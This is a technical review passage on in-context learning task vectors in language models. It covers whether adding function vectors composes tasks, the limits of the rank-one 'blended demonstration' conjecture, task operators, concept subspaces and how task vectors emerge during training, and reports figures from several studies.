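A vector gets more weight if it makes the correct answer to the example more likely. For an object above and to the right, the vectors for "above" and "right of" should therefore get the most weight. The combined vector reached 16.8% in OpenFlamingo and 45.1% in Qwen3-VL, while four demonstrations in the prompt reached 8.1% and 28.7%.

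These gains don't establish that the model combined two directions. The test scenes had objects in all four diagonal positions, so a vector that meant only "above" could lead the model to choose between the two upper objects and be right about half the time. Fu and colleagues compared the combined vector with prompts but not with the best single vector, a comparison needed to tell whether the second direction helped.

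## Adding two vectors to perform a combined task

Most of the experiments so far keep the task fixed and change the prompt. Adding two vectors is another way to test whether they are abstract. If they encode reusable relations, their sum should specify a new task, just as "opposite of" and "in French" together specify a French opposite. There is less reason to expect this if each vector is tied to one format, because the sum would contain two sets of format information that could conflict.

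This is a harder test than adding vectors from examples and instructions for the same task, or combining directions such as "above" and "right of" in an image. But a working sum wouldn't prove that the vectors hold the relations themselves. Each vector could instead trigger a separate procedure, and the two could work together if the result of one reaches the other.

Researchers use "composition" for three different operations:

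| Operation | Example | Input | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining a selection to a transformation | Take the last item and name its capital | Italy, Russia, France | Paris |
| Chaining two transformations | Find the opposite and translate it into French | clean | sale |
| Mixing two tasks | Find the opposite or translate into French | clean | dirty, or propre |

Mixing doesn't create a new task, since either of the old answers counts. Evidence that vectors mix is therefore not evidence that they chain.

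### The parallelogram test

In 2023, Todd and colleagues tested whether a selection and a transformation can be joined by arithmetic. They used short lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". For this list, the task First-Copy gives "Italy", Last-Copy gives "France" and First-Capital gives "Rome". They extracted a function vector for each task and combined the three to get a vector for Last-Capital, which should give "Paris":

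$$v^*_{\text{Last-Capital}} = v_{\text{Last-Copy}} + v_{\text{First-Capital}} - v_{\text{First-Copy}}$$

To see why this might work, suppose that each vector is a sum of one part for the selection, one for the transformation, and a part $c$ that all the list tasks share. Then

$$(s_{\text{last}} + t_{\text{copy}} + c) + (s_{\text{first}} + t_{\text{capital}} + c) - (s_{\text{first}} + t_{\text{copy}} + c) = s_{\text{last}} + t_{\text{capital}} + c$$

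The subtraction removes "first" and "copy" and stops the shared part from counting twice. The four vectors would form the corners of a parallelogram, which gives the test its name.

Todd and colleagues did the same with seven other transformations. The table compares three ways of making the model do the combined task: ten examples in the prompt, a vector extracted directly from such examples, and the calculated sum. The percentages cover all queries, including those the model gets wrong with examples in the prompt.

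| Applied to the last item | GPT-J, examples | GPT-J, direct vector | GPT-J, sum | Llama 2 70B, examples | Llama 2 70B, direct vector | Llama 2 70B, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 32% | 15% | 60% | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| Capitalised first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% | 67% | 60% | 68% |
| Product to company | 35% | 30% | 41% | 49% | 34% | 34% |
| Capitalisation | 91% | 64% | 76% | 99% | 93% | 95% |
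| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% | 98% | 93% | 94% |
| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% | 98% | 69% | 69% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% | 67% | 43% | 47% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% | 84% | 13% | 17% |

In GPT-J, the sum of the two vectors did better than ten examples on three tasks, especially on capital cities, but almost completely failed on antonyms and French translation.

The direct vector is a better comparison for the sum than the examples are, because it shows how well any function vector can do the combined task. If the equation above held exactly, the sum and the direct vector would be identical. In Llama 2 70B, their accuracies were within 8 points of each other on all eight tasks, which is good evidence for something like this additive structure. The sum failed on translation in this model too, but so did the direct vector. The failure there comes from function vectors representing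 the task poorly, however researchers obtain them, rather than from addition.

The pattern doesn't hold in every model. In Llama 2 13B, the sum reached only 37% on capital cities, compared with 73% for the direct vector, and also did worse on antonyms and translation. In GPT-J, the sum beat the direct vector by 45 points on capital cities, which the equation doesn't predict either. GPT-J may do the three simpler tasks more reliably than the combined one, and so yield cleaner vectors for them.

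The comparison also lacks an important control, the accuracy of each component vector by itself. The last country in the list is closest to the answer, so the First-Capital vector alone might sometimes produce "Paris". The most impressive sum is also on a task where simply promoting likely answer words already achieves a lot in GPT-J.

Todd and colleagues suggest that the sums work because the model uses separate mechanisms to select a word from the context and to transform it. One part of the sum could then direct the model to the last item while another sets the transformation. This explanation is plausible and fits the results for Llama 2 70B. It also implies that adding two transformations might fail, since both would compete for the same mechanism. The parallelogram test doesn't cover that case.

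### Selecting by grammar instead of position

Negation requires a harder selection than "first" or "last", which are very simple. In "I do not call customer service often", the word "not" is the negation cue, and "call customer service often" is its scope, the part of the sentence that it negates. To find the scope, a model has to find the cue and then work out which words depend on it.

Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, extracted function vectors and hidden-state task vectors from GPT-J and Qwen3-4B for two steps, finding the negation cue and finding its scope. They didn't add any vectors together, but they tested the vectors that such a sum would combine. At the best layers, vectors for finding the cue were about 90% accurate in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B, counting only sentences that the model handled correctly with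 ten examples. Vectors for the scope reached between 0% and 50%, depending on the model and the output format.

Long answers explain part of this difference, because two of the three formats required the model to write out several words. In the remaining format, the model only had to give the last word of the scope, and the vectors still did poorly. That format is itself a combined task, in which the model identifies the scope and then selects its last word. Even with ten examples in the prompt, GPT-J got only 24.5% of the answers right and Qwen3-4B 32.6%, while a simple heuristic got 56.9%.

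The good results for the cue also call for some caution. Every sentence contained "not", "no" or "n't", so a vector could do well by promoting those few words without encoding anything about negation. A heuristic also matched the models' accuracy on this task. The study's one good vector is therefore for a selection that may not need any grammar, and its vectors were weak for a selection that clearly needs it.

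### Addition has no order

The most serious objection to adding vectors is that the sum doesn't preserve how the parts relate to each other. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives an example. If a network represents a scene by adding a vector for each animal, a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck get the same representation.

The same is true of tasks. For any two task vectors, $v_f + v_g = v_g + v_f$, but doing $f$ and then $g$ often gives a different result from doing $g$ and then $f$. One pair of text tasks that shows this is dropping the last letter of a word and reversing the word:

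| Order | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop, then reverse | clean → clea → aelc | aelc |
| Reverse, then drop | clean → naelc → nael | nael |

A plain sum of the two vectors can't specify which answer is right, though it might still produce one of them reliably. For instance, if the model's procedure for dropping letters ran in earlier layers than its procedure for reversing, the sum could always lead to "aelc". But the model would then determine the order, and no sum of those two vectors would give "nael".

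The parallelogram test avoids this problem because its tasks give the same answer in either order. A model can pick the last country and name its capital, or name all the capitals and pick the last one:

$$f\big(\text{last}(x_1, \dots, x_n)\big) = \text{last}\big(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)\big)$$

This holds for all eight transformations in the table, so even a perfect score would not answer the objection. Combining antonyms with translation has the same limitation, because "clean" leads to "sale" (French for "dirty") through either English "dirty" or French "propre".

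Wattenberg and Viégas describe a remedy, which is to multiply each vector by its own matrix before adding:

$$r = A v_f + B v_g$$

Swapping the tasks now gives $A v_g + B v_f$, which is generally a different vector. If $A$ and $B$ are suitable matrices, such as random rotations, a later part of the network can also recover what was in each position. Attention heads do something loosely similar, since each one multiplies what it reads by its own matrix before writing to the residual stream. A transformer could therefore represent an ordered pair of tasks in a single vector. But adding two function vectors directly leaves out these matrices, and a researcher can't supply them without knowing which ones the model responds to.

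The word puzzle is a poor basis for an experiment because models are bad at it. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) included dropping a word's last letter and then reversing the result among its 18 chained tasks. Out of 2,946 words, Llama 3 3B got both the separate steps and the chain right for fewer than ten. Adding 10 to a number and doubling it would be a fairer test, since the same model could do enough of these for analysis. The order matters here too, because 5 becomes 30 if the addition comes first and 20 if the doubling does. One could extract a vector for each step and for each order of the chain, then check whether the sum of the two step vectors behaves like either chain vector.

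### Sums of trained vectors

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention*, did add vectors for two transformations, but they obtained the vectors by training. For each task, they took ten input-output pairs, kept Llama 3 8B's weights fixed, and searched for the vector $\Delta$ that made the right outputs most likely when added to layer 4. Ten examples are very few for choosing 4,096 numbers, so they also penalised large entries and the use of many attention heads:

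$$\min_{\Delta} \; \text{Loss}(\Delta) + \gamma \lVert \Delta \rVert_1 + \lambda \sum_h \lVert \Delta_h \rVert_2$$

Here $\Delta_h$ is the part of the vector for head $h$. They then added the vector for translation to the one for antonyms or synonyms, and compared the sum with a vector trained on ten examples of the whole chain. The last column of the table gives the product of the two separate vectors' accuracies, which is roughly the accuracy one would expect if the model carried out two independent steps.

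| Chained task | Sum of two vectors | Vector trained on the chain | Product of separate accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| French antonym | 32% | 55% | 41% |
| German antonym | 24% | 55% | 32% |
| French synonym | 64% | 77% | 28% |
| German synonym | 60% | 78% | 22% |

The synonym results are the weakest evidence, although they look best. The sums scored 64% and 60%, more than twice what two independent steps would score and far above the synonym vector's 35% on English synonyms. A likely reason is that a word and its synonym often share a translation. "Big" and "large" can both become "grand" in French, so a model could answer correctly by translating the input, even if the synonym vector had no effect. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how well the translation vector does by itself.

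This shortcut doesn't work for antonyms, because translating "clean" gives "propre", not "sale". The sums scored about three quarters of what independent steps would give, and roughly half of what a vector trained on the chain achieved. Their scores varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points for French antonyms. Even so, 32% and 24% are too high for a model that only translates or only finds opposites, so the model must be doing some chaining.

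What this implies for ordinary task vectors is less clear. A trained vector can use any direction that produces the right answers, whether or not the model ever produces that direction while it reads examples. The result therefore shows that the later layers can respond to two task signals at once, but not that in-context learning creates signals that add up in this way. (The paper also compares its vectors with extracted ones, but in that comparison ten examples in the prompt gave no exact matches at all for French, antonyms or synonyms. Llama 3 8B is much better than that, so something was probably wrong with the baseline.)

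Whether adding vectors can chain two tasks may also depend on how the model normally does the combined task. Khandelwal and Pavlick decoded the residual stream of Llama 3 3B into words as the model produced Spanish antonyms from examples. The English antonym appeared in the middle layers, before the Spanish answer. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director's name, even when the model gave the right year. Adding a vector for "director of" to one for "birth year of" might fail because the model doesn't seem to use those two steps. However, decoding can miss information that the model stores in another form, so the director's name may still have been present.

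### Combining two tasks on graphs

Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025) ran the most recent test with extracted vectors in *AlgoTrace*. They extracted one function vector for naming the last node of a path and another for naming the node with the higher reward. In the combined task, the model is given two paths and some rewards, and must name whichever of the two last nodes has the higher reward. In one example, the paths are B-O-Q-D-A and C-W-V, and the rewards are 65 for A, 15 for V, and 75 and 45 for Y. Y has the highest reward but isn't on either path, so the answer is A.

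In Llama 3 8B, adding both vectors to a prompt without examples made the right answer almost as likely as giving examples of the combined task did. Each vector also helped on its own, but less than the sum did. Lippl and colleagues then tested Phi-4, a version of Phi-4 trained for reasoning, and several Qwen models. The sum worked in only some of these models, so the researchers conclude that models may combine tasks in different ways.

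The model may be adding up two preferences rather than following steps, even though the order of the steps seems to matter in this task. A model that first picked the node with the highest reward would choose Y, which doesn't end a path. With two preferences, one vector could raise the probability of A and V because they end paths, while the other raises the probability of each node according to its reward. A would then have the highest probability if the increase for ending a path outweighed the effect of its reward being 10 points lower than Y's. Adding preferences requires no order, but it wouldn't work for reversing a word or doubling a number, where one step needs the result of the other.

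### Mixing two tasks

Combining preferences can also make two answers likely at once. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts that mixed examples of several tasks. They found that the correct answers to more than one task became likely at the same time, which they call task superposition. One prompt contained 20 examples each of sums answered in digits, English, French and Spanish. For "91 + 83", Llama 3 70B divided nearly all of its probability among the four correct forms of the answer (52%, 22%, 13% and 11%).

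Xiong and colleagues then looked for the same effect in hidden-state task vectors from Llama 3 8B. Vectors from mixed prompts lay between the vectors for the separate tasks, at positions that roughly matched each task's share of the examples. They observed this in a two-dimensional projection chosen to separate the tasks, so the mixed vectors could still differ in directions the plot leaves out.

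They also made mixtures directly, by taking a weighted average of two vectors and patching it into a prompt with no examples:

$$v_\lambda = \lambda v_1 + (1 - \lambda) v_2$$

Combining the vectors for writing a number in German and in Italian usually made the two translations the model's top two answers. But unrelated answers received much more of the probability than with mixed examples, and the balance between the two tasks followed $\lambda$ less closely. Xiong and colleagues therefore conclude that averaging is enough to produce superposition but doesn't fully explain it.

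This result matters for chaining because the average of two vectors points in the same direction as their sum and is half as long. The arithmetic alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model will combine two tasks or choose between them. Xiong and colleagues' task pairs couldn't reveal chaining, since a number can't sensibly be written in German and Italian at once. Adding an antonym vector to a French translation vector would be more informative. If the model gives "sale" for "clean", it has chained the tasks, whereas high probabilities for both "dirty" and "propre" would mean it has only mixed them. Reporting those probabilities alongside the accuracy would make studies of vector addition easier to interpret.

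### How well models compose tasks from examples

A vector extracted from examples is unlikely to combine tasks well if the model can't combine them when the examples are in its prompt. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how often a model fails at a chained task even though it gets each step right separately. On four chained tasks, this happened in 72% of cases for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 39% for the 405-billion-parameter one. It happened in 18% of cases for OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model that reasons in writing before it answers.

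In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked whether models can learn two skills from separate examples and combine them. They marked each skill with an arbitrary symbol. For instance, an asterisk meant "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign meant "swap the two words", so "Rich Humble" with both symbols should become "Proud Poor". The prompts contained examples of each skill and a few of the combination. The researchers tested nine such combinations on 12 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

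More examples of the combination helped, as expected, but more examples of the separate skills usually made the models worse at combining them. The models often performed just one of the skills, and they did so more often when the prompt contained more examples of it. This looks like task superposition, where the balance between answers depends on the share of examples for each task. Wang and colleagues' finding that a function vector is close to a weighted sum of parts, one from each demonstration, may explain this. Examples of two separate skills would add up to a mixture of two task vectors, and the model would perform one skill or the other instead of chaining them. This explanation remains a conjecture because Liu and colleagues didn't extract any vectors.

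With 30 examples of each skill and two of the combination, average accuracy ranged from 33% in the smallest Llama model to 81% in Llama 2 70B. Adding vectors could exceed these figures, because a model given examples must first infer the task from them, and a vector can skip that step. This may be why GPT-J did better on capital cities with the summed vector than with ten examples.

Part of the difficulty seems to be working out how the skills fit together. When the examples of the combination also showed the intermediate result, accuracy rose in seven models and fell in five. Liu and colleagues then numbered the steps and rewrote each single-skill example to show which step it belonged to, with question marks in place of the missing step. Accuracy was higher than with unnumbered steps in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 14 points. The numbering shows the order of the two skills, which a plain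 sum of their vectors can't represent.

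## Tasks that a single vector cannot carry

In Llama 2 70B, a function vector for translating the last word of a list into French did much worse than prompting with the examples it was extracted from. The vector was tested on its original task, so this failure differs from the one Opiełka and colleagues found when function vectors were moved between formats. A vector that fails only after such a move probably depends on its original format. If it also fails in that format, it may have lost information that the examples contained, or the model may never have gathered that information in one place.

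In 2023, Hendel and colleagues found that a single vector was enough for simple tasks with one-token answers, but they warned that more complex tasks might need something more elaborate.

### One blended demonstration

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose a specific limit on what a hidden-state task vector can do. Their linear combination conjecture has two parts. The vector is a weighted blend of the demonstrations, and injecting it has the same effect as putting one blended demonstration in the prompt. For "hot → cold, big → small", this would be a single pair whose input mixes "hot" with "big" and whose output mixes "cold" with "small". (The 2026 version of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* speaks more loosely of a "representative" demonstration distilled from the originals.)

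They derive the conjecture in a linear transformer, a simplified model without the nonlinear steps of a real one. Each demonstration is a pair of vectors with $y_i = W x_i$, and the model has to infer the matrix $W$. An attention layer can do this by taking one step of gradient descent from zero, which gives the estimate

$$W' \propto \sum_i y_i x_i^\top = Y X^\top$$

where the columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the inputs and outputs. If the prompts also contain arrows, training can lead the first layer to collect a blend of all the pairs at each arrow. With blending weights $\beta$, the blended input is $X\beta$ and the blended output is $Y\beta$. Injecting this blend into a prompt without demonstrations gives the model one pair to learn from:

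$$W'_{\text{vector}} \propto (Y\beta)(X\beta)^\top$$

This matrix has rank one, so every output lies on the line spanned by $Y\beta$. The query can only change the output's length or reverse its sign.

Dong and colleagues also found signs of blending in real language models. They measured how much the answer depended on each connection between tokens. At layer 10, the answer in each demonstration mainly drew on its own pair. At layer 12, just before the layer where injection worked best, the last arrow drew on all the answers. Later demonstrations also affected the vector more than earlier ones, as a version of the theory predicts for models that process text from left to right.

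### Swapping two vectors

A small example shows what the blend loses. Take two perpendicular vectors $x$ and $y$ of length 1, and let the task be to swap them. The demonstrations are $x \to y$ and $y \to x$. If the model keeps them separate, its estimate is exactly right:

$$W' = y x^\top + x y^\top, \qquad W'x = y, \qquad W'y = x$$

This map has rank two, because its outputs point in two different directions. Now blend the demonstrations equally. The blended input and the blended output are both $x + y$, so

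$$W'_{\text{vector}} = (x+y)(x+y)^\top, \qquad W'_{\text{vector}}\,x = x+y, \qquad W'_{\text{vector}}\,y = x+y$$

The model gives the same answer to both queries, which contains equal amounts of the right vector and the wrong one. Unequal positive weights break the tie, but the model still gets one query wrong. If $x \to y$ has more weight, the model leans towards $y$ for both queries.

Dong and colleagues prove that a rank-one matrix $W$ can swap two vectors $x$ and $y$ only if $x = y$ or $x = -y$. Both vectors are outputs of $W$, so they lie along the same line and $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Then $x = Wy = cWx = cy = c^2x$, so $c$ must be 1 or −1.

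The proof concerns exact outputs, but a language model only has to rank the right word first. With weights of 1 and −1, the blended demonstration turns $x$ into $y - x$ and $y$ into $x - y$. The right vector then scores higher than the wrong one for both queries, even though the matrix still has rank one. Deriving chance-level accuracy therefore requires the further assumption that the demonstrations enter the blend with the same sign.

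### A mapping joined to its inverse

To test the limit in real models, Dong and colleagues joined mappings to their inverses. They call these bijection tasks. In "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", for example, the model has to change the case of each letter, whichever case it starts in. Every input has one correct answer, so this isn't the same as mixing two tasks that both accept the same input. The table gives accuracy in Llama 7B with ten demonstrations, and with a hidden-state vector in their place:

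| Mapping | Forward, examples | Forward, vector | Reverse, examples | Reverse, vector | Joined, examples | Joined, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 100% | 91% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 55% |
| English to French | 83% | 84% | 82% | 70% | 54% | 35% |
| English to Italian | 84% | 78% | 82% | 74% | 70% | 47% |
| English to Spanish | 92% | 88% | 89% | 75% | 64% | 43% |
| Present to "-ing" form | 99% | 95% | 100% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
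| Present to past | 98% | 91% | 99% | 96% | 52% | 33% |
| Present to past perfect | 82% | 82% | 94% | 65% | 55% | 33% |
| Singular to plural | 88% | 78% | 94% | 89% | 76% | 51% |
| Copying a letter | – | – | – | – | 100% | 98% |
| Antonym | – | – | – | – | 83% | 73% |

The uppercase task is the clearest failure. The model does the joined task perfectly when given examples, so the task isn't too hard for it. With the vector instead, it usually produces the right letter but doesn't reliably use the right case.

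The other tasks are harder to interpret because the model also did much worse on them with examples in the prompt. On past tenses, it scored 98% and 99% on the separate mappings but only 52% when they were joined, so the vector's score of 33% is only partly due to the vector itself.

Six of the eight scores are below 50%, although Dong and colleagues describe the vector's results as close to random guessing at that level. A better baseline is the score the vector would get if it did each separate mapping as well as before but in a randomly chosen direction. For French, this is half the average of 84% and 70%, or 38.5%, and the actual score was 35%. If half the queries go each way, all the joined scores except past tense are within 10 points of this baseline. This supports the idea that the vector mainly loses the direction of the mapping.

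Copying and antonyms did much better, and Dong and colleagues link them to the two exceptions in the proof, $x = y$ and $x = -y$. But they don't show that the model represents "sad" as the negative of "happy". A simpler explanation is that both tasks are their own inverses, so a single instruction, such as "give the opposite", covers both directions.

### How much the theory explains

The rank-one argument predicts too many failures. Even the ordinary uppercase task needs outputs for "A", "B" and the rest of the alphabet, which can't all lie along one line unless the model represents the letters in an unusual way, yet the vector scored 91%. Copying has the same problem, because the exception for $x = y$ covers only one letter, not all 26.

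The missing information probably comes from the query, which is still in the prompt. Later layers can read the letter from the query and use the vector only to set the case. The vector would then fail on the joined task because it sets the same case for every query. A vector used this way resembles a trigger for one fixed procedure more than a rank-one matrix, but it leads to the same errors.

The way researchers extract the vector could also cause these errors. If Dong and colleagues ended the extraction prompt with an irrelevant query, as Hendel and colleagues did, the state at the last arrow could already encode how to answer that query. After "a → A, B → b, c →", for instance, the state may encode an uppercase answer, and copying it would make the model answer the query "D" in uppercase too, when the correct answer is "d". Sorting the errors by the case of the irrelevant query would show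 whether this happens.

In the linear transformer, a vector did about as well as one ordinary demonstration. In Llama 13B, a vector did better than one demonstration in four of five groups of tasks. For grammatical tasks such as plurals, accuracy was 85% with the vector and 56% with one demonstration. These results don't refute the conjecture, since a blend of ten examples could be more informative than any one of them, but they show that "one demonstration" is only a loose description of the vector's effect.

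Linear theory may still be a useful approximation for some purposes. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2026) found that the effect of an injected vector passes through a transformer's later layers largely linearly. However, the bijection tasks depend on how the vector interacts with the query, which is separate from how its effect passes through later layers. The paper also found that vectors trained directly were more accurate than extracted ones and worked at arbitrary layers and positions. Training such a vector on a joined task would help show whether the failure comes from the extraction method or from the limits of a single vector.

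Dong and colleagues tested only hidden-state vectors, so their results don't establish the same limit for function vectors. Wang and colleagues found that function vectors are close to a weighted sum with one term per demonstration, which is some evidence that they are blends too. But researchers add function vectors to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, and later layers may use the two kinds of vector differently.

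### Injecting several vectors

In the linear model, more vectors can repair the damage because each one acts as another demonstration. For the swap, combining a blend with weights 1 and 1 and a blend with weights 1 and −1 recovers the correct map, apart from a factor of two:

$$(x+y)(x+y)^\top + (y-x)(x-y)^\top = 2\,(y x^\top + x y^\top)$$

Dong and colleagues tried something similar in Llama 13B. They kept one to four examples in the prompt and injected a different vector at every arrow. These are the average results for the bijection tasks:

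| Examples in the prompt | No vector | Vector at the last arrow | Vectors at all arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| 4 | 67.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |

The extra vectors added only 1.3 to 2.1 points, about as much as the scores varied between runs, though they raised the score every time. The gain was probably small partly because vectors from different prompts for the same task tend to be similar. The repair in the linear model works only if the blends differ, so adding nearly identical blends would help little.

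In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) also report evidence for several more specific vectors rather than a single one, and conclude that models distribute their knowledge of a task.

### Task operators

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, propose an alternative that changes every attention head in the model. It starts from an exact identity. Let $u$ be a head's output with demonstrations in the prompt, and $u'$ its output when it can't attend to them. Then

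$$u = w\,u' + b$$

where $w$ is the share of the head's attention that goes to tokens outside the demonstrations, and $b$ is the information it brings in from the demonstrations. If a head gives them 70% of its attention, for example, $w$ is 0.3. The head then keeps 30% of what it would otherwise have written and adds $b$.

To build a task operator, Xiong and colleagues ran the model on 32 queries with the same eight demonstrations and averaged $w$ and $b$ for each head. They kept a separate average for each fixed token of the template, such as "Output", one shared average for the words of the query, and another for the words of the answer. They then applied these averages to new queries without demonstrations. Although $w$ and $b$ stay fixed, $w$ multiplies what the head computes from the new query, so the operator's effect depends on the input.

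The identity holds exactly for each prompt, but the averages are only approximations for new prompts, though they seem to be good ones. Across four models and three tasks, the standard deviation of $w$ was less than 10% of its mean at 81% of the places measured, and the direction of $b$ was nearly constant at 92% of them.

Xiong and colleagues tested operators on tasks that included translating words into French and three operations on strings of 5 to 12 letters, namely capitalising them, reversing their order and removing repeated letters. Without examples or vectors, the models scored between 0% and 2% on these tasks:

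| Model and method | French | Uppercase | Reverse | Remove repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, eight examples | 69% | 100% | 67% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B, hidden-state vector | 49% | 95% | 9% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, function vector | 37% | 98% | 21% | 57% |
| Qwen3-8B, task operator | 67% | 100% | 60% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, eight examples | 71% | 100% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hidden-state vector | 53% | 88% | 6% | 2% |
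| Llama 3.1 8B, function vector | 64% | 51% | 6% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, task operator | 72% | 100% | 52% | 28% |

A single vector can make a model capitalise a whole string, so a long answer alone doesn't make a task impossible for one. Reversing a string is harder because the model has to find a different letter of the input at each step. In Qwen3-8B, the function vector reached 57% on removing repeats, so other kinds of task vector can sometimes work where a hidden-state vector fails.

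Xiong and colleagues attribute much of the operator's success to the input-dependent scaling. They tested this in Qwen3-4B by applying the operator only at the template tokens. With both $w$ and $b$, it scored 67% on French translation and 100% on uppercase. With only one of them, it scored 0% on every word and string task. This shows that the operator needs both parts, but the result doesn't extend to every method, since hidden-state vectors reached 44% on French translation and 92% on uppercase in the same model without any scaling.

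For reversal, the number of places where the operator acts seems to matter more than the scaling. Acting at the template tokens alone, it reached only 8% accuracy. Adding the query tokens raised this to 18%, and adding the answer tokens raised it to 39%. The full operator is also much larger than a task vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, it has about 130,000 numbers for each position, compared with 4,096 in a hidden-state vector. Keeping only the most important 1% of the places where it acts generally reduced accuracy on the string tasks to almost zero, while keeping 20% worked nearly as well as the full operator for uppercase and reversal.

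None of this tests transfer between formats. Xiong and colleagues tried three templates ("Input/Output", "Q/A" and an arrow), but they always tested the operator in the template they had extracted it from. Its accuracy on French stayed between 62% and 72% in all four models. In Qwen3-8B, its accuracy on removing repeats was 66%, 37% and 8% in the three templates, although the examples themselves also worked less well in the last two. Moving an operator to a new template would also require a way to match positions, since each token of the old template has its own values.

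Xiong and colleagues moved operators between reasoning tasks. An operator from school mathematics problems raised Qwen3-8B's score on competition mathematics from 19% to 42%, while an operator from competition mathematics itself raised it to 51%. The school mathematics operator didn't help with multiple-choice science questions, where the score went from 21.2% to 20.7%. They conclude that the operator contains a partly general reasoning signal. However, their scoring method relied on finding the words "The answer is", which appear in all the examples, so an operator that made the model use this phrase could raise the score without improving its reasoning.

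### Concept subspaces

A set of directions can encode more than a single vector can. For example, a rank-two map like the swap needs outputs in two directions. In the study of factual relations described earlier, Tang and colleagues found that 73 directions in Llama 3 8B were enough to restore most of the accuracy lost on corrupted prompts.

They call this set of directions a concept subspace. To find it, they collected activations $H$ from prompts covering 34 relations and the output vectors $Y$ of the correct answers, and computed how the two vary together:

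$$C = \frac{1}{n} H^\top Y$$

A singular value decomposition then ranks the directions in $H$ by how strongly they vary with the answers, and the method keeps the smallest set that accounts for 98% of this shared variation. In Qwen2.5 7B, the same method gave 45 directions out of 3,584, and patching them restored 84% of the lost accuracy.

In a further test, patching in activations from a prompt for another relation made the model switch relations 59% of the time when the patch was restricted to the concept subspace. The rate was only 2% to 3% with the same number of random directions or directions from an unrelated task.

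The residual stream outside the concept subspace carries more task information than their main result suggests. In another experiment, they took the change that examples make to the residual stream and added parts of it to prompts without examples. The part outside the subspace gave 39% accuracy with one example and 58% with twelve. The part inside gave 51% and about 66%, and the examples themselves gave 55% and 75%.

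These results also don't show that 73 directions can replace a task vector. Tang and colleagues repaired a corrupted prompt using activations from a correct prompt with the same query, and those activations may already contain the answer. A task vector is taken from one query and has to work on others, which is much harder. A good test would be to average the activations within the subspace over many queries and use that average on a bijection task.

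They compared prompt formats but didn't move activations between them. They measured how well activations for five relations in three formats clustered by relation and by format, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the full residual stream, the scores were 0.11 for relation and 0.13 for format. In the concept subspace, they were 0.41 for relation and −0.01 for format. This is promising for transfer, but activations can also cluster by relation if they mostly encode the answers, since answers to the same relation tend to be similar.

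### When task vectors form during training

Both alternatives assume that the model has already learned to store task information in its activations, but small models trained from scratch don't always store it in one place. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on artificial tasks, such as inferring the weights of a linear function from input-output pairs. They then extracted a hidden state from a prompt with examples and injected it into a prompt without them.

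In a three-layer model, the vector gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for random guessing, but it was still less accurate than having the examples in the prompt. Deeper models spread the task information over several layers, so a single vector captured it less well. The vectors were clearest just before more examples stopped helping (after about four examples in some models) and became weaker in longer prompts.

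Vectors formed only when each output directly followed its input. The researchers found no sign of them when an extra token separated the two, like the arrow in Hendel and colleagues' prompts. This fits poorly with the theory of Dong and colleagues, in which the blend forms at such a token. Yang and colleagues suggest that large language models use the arrow because they have already learned its meaning. The theory itself may also explain the result, since in a linear transformer the blends improve predictions only if training randomly deletes tokens, in which case they serve as backups.

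Yang and colleagues then made the models form vectors by adding a second term to the training objective. For each number of examples $i$, the model had to predict the next output from the examples, and also predict an output from a new input $x$ and the vector $\tau_i$ alone:

$$\text{Loss} = \sum_i \Big[ \ell(\text{prediction from } i \text{ examples}) + \ell(\text{prediction from } x \text{ and } \tau_i) \Big]$$

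In ordinary models with eight layers, the vectors worked barely better than chance. With the new objective, they worked almost as well as examples if they formed in a middle or late layer. Models trained with it also did as well as ordinary models, or better, on unfamiliar prompts, such as those where the function was quadratic instead of linear or changed partway through. These prompts kept the same layout, so they test generalisation to new tasks, not new formats.

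A single vector can therefore fail on a task because nothing has required the model to gather the information in one place, or because the model may not have identified the task well. In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) found that a small transformer learned to encode tasks as distinct activations at the same time as it learned to use them. In pretrained models of 2 to 70 billion parameters, the quality of this encoding predicted how well the model learned from examples. Fine-tuning the earlier layers could improve both the encoding and the model's accuracy more than fine-tuning the later ones.
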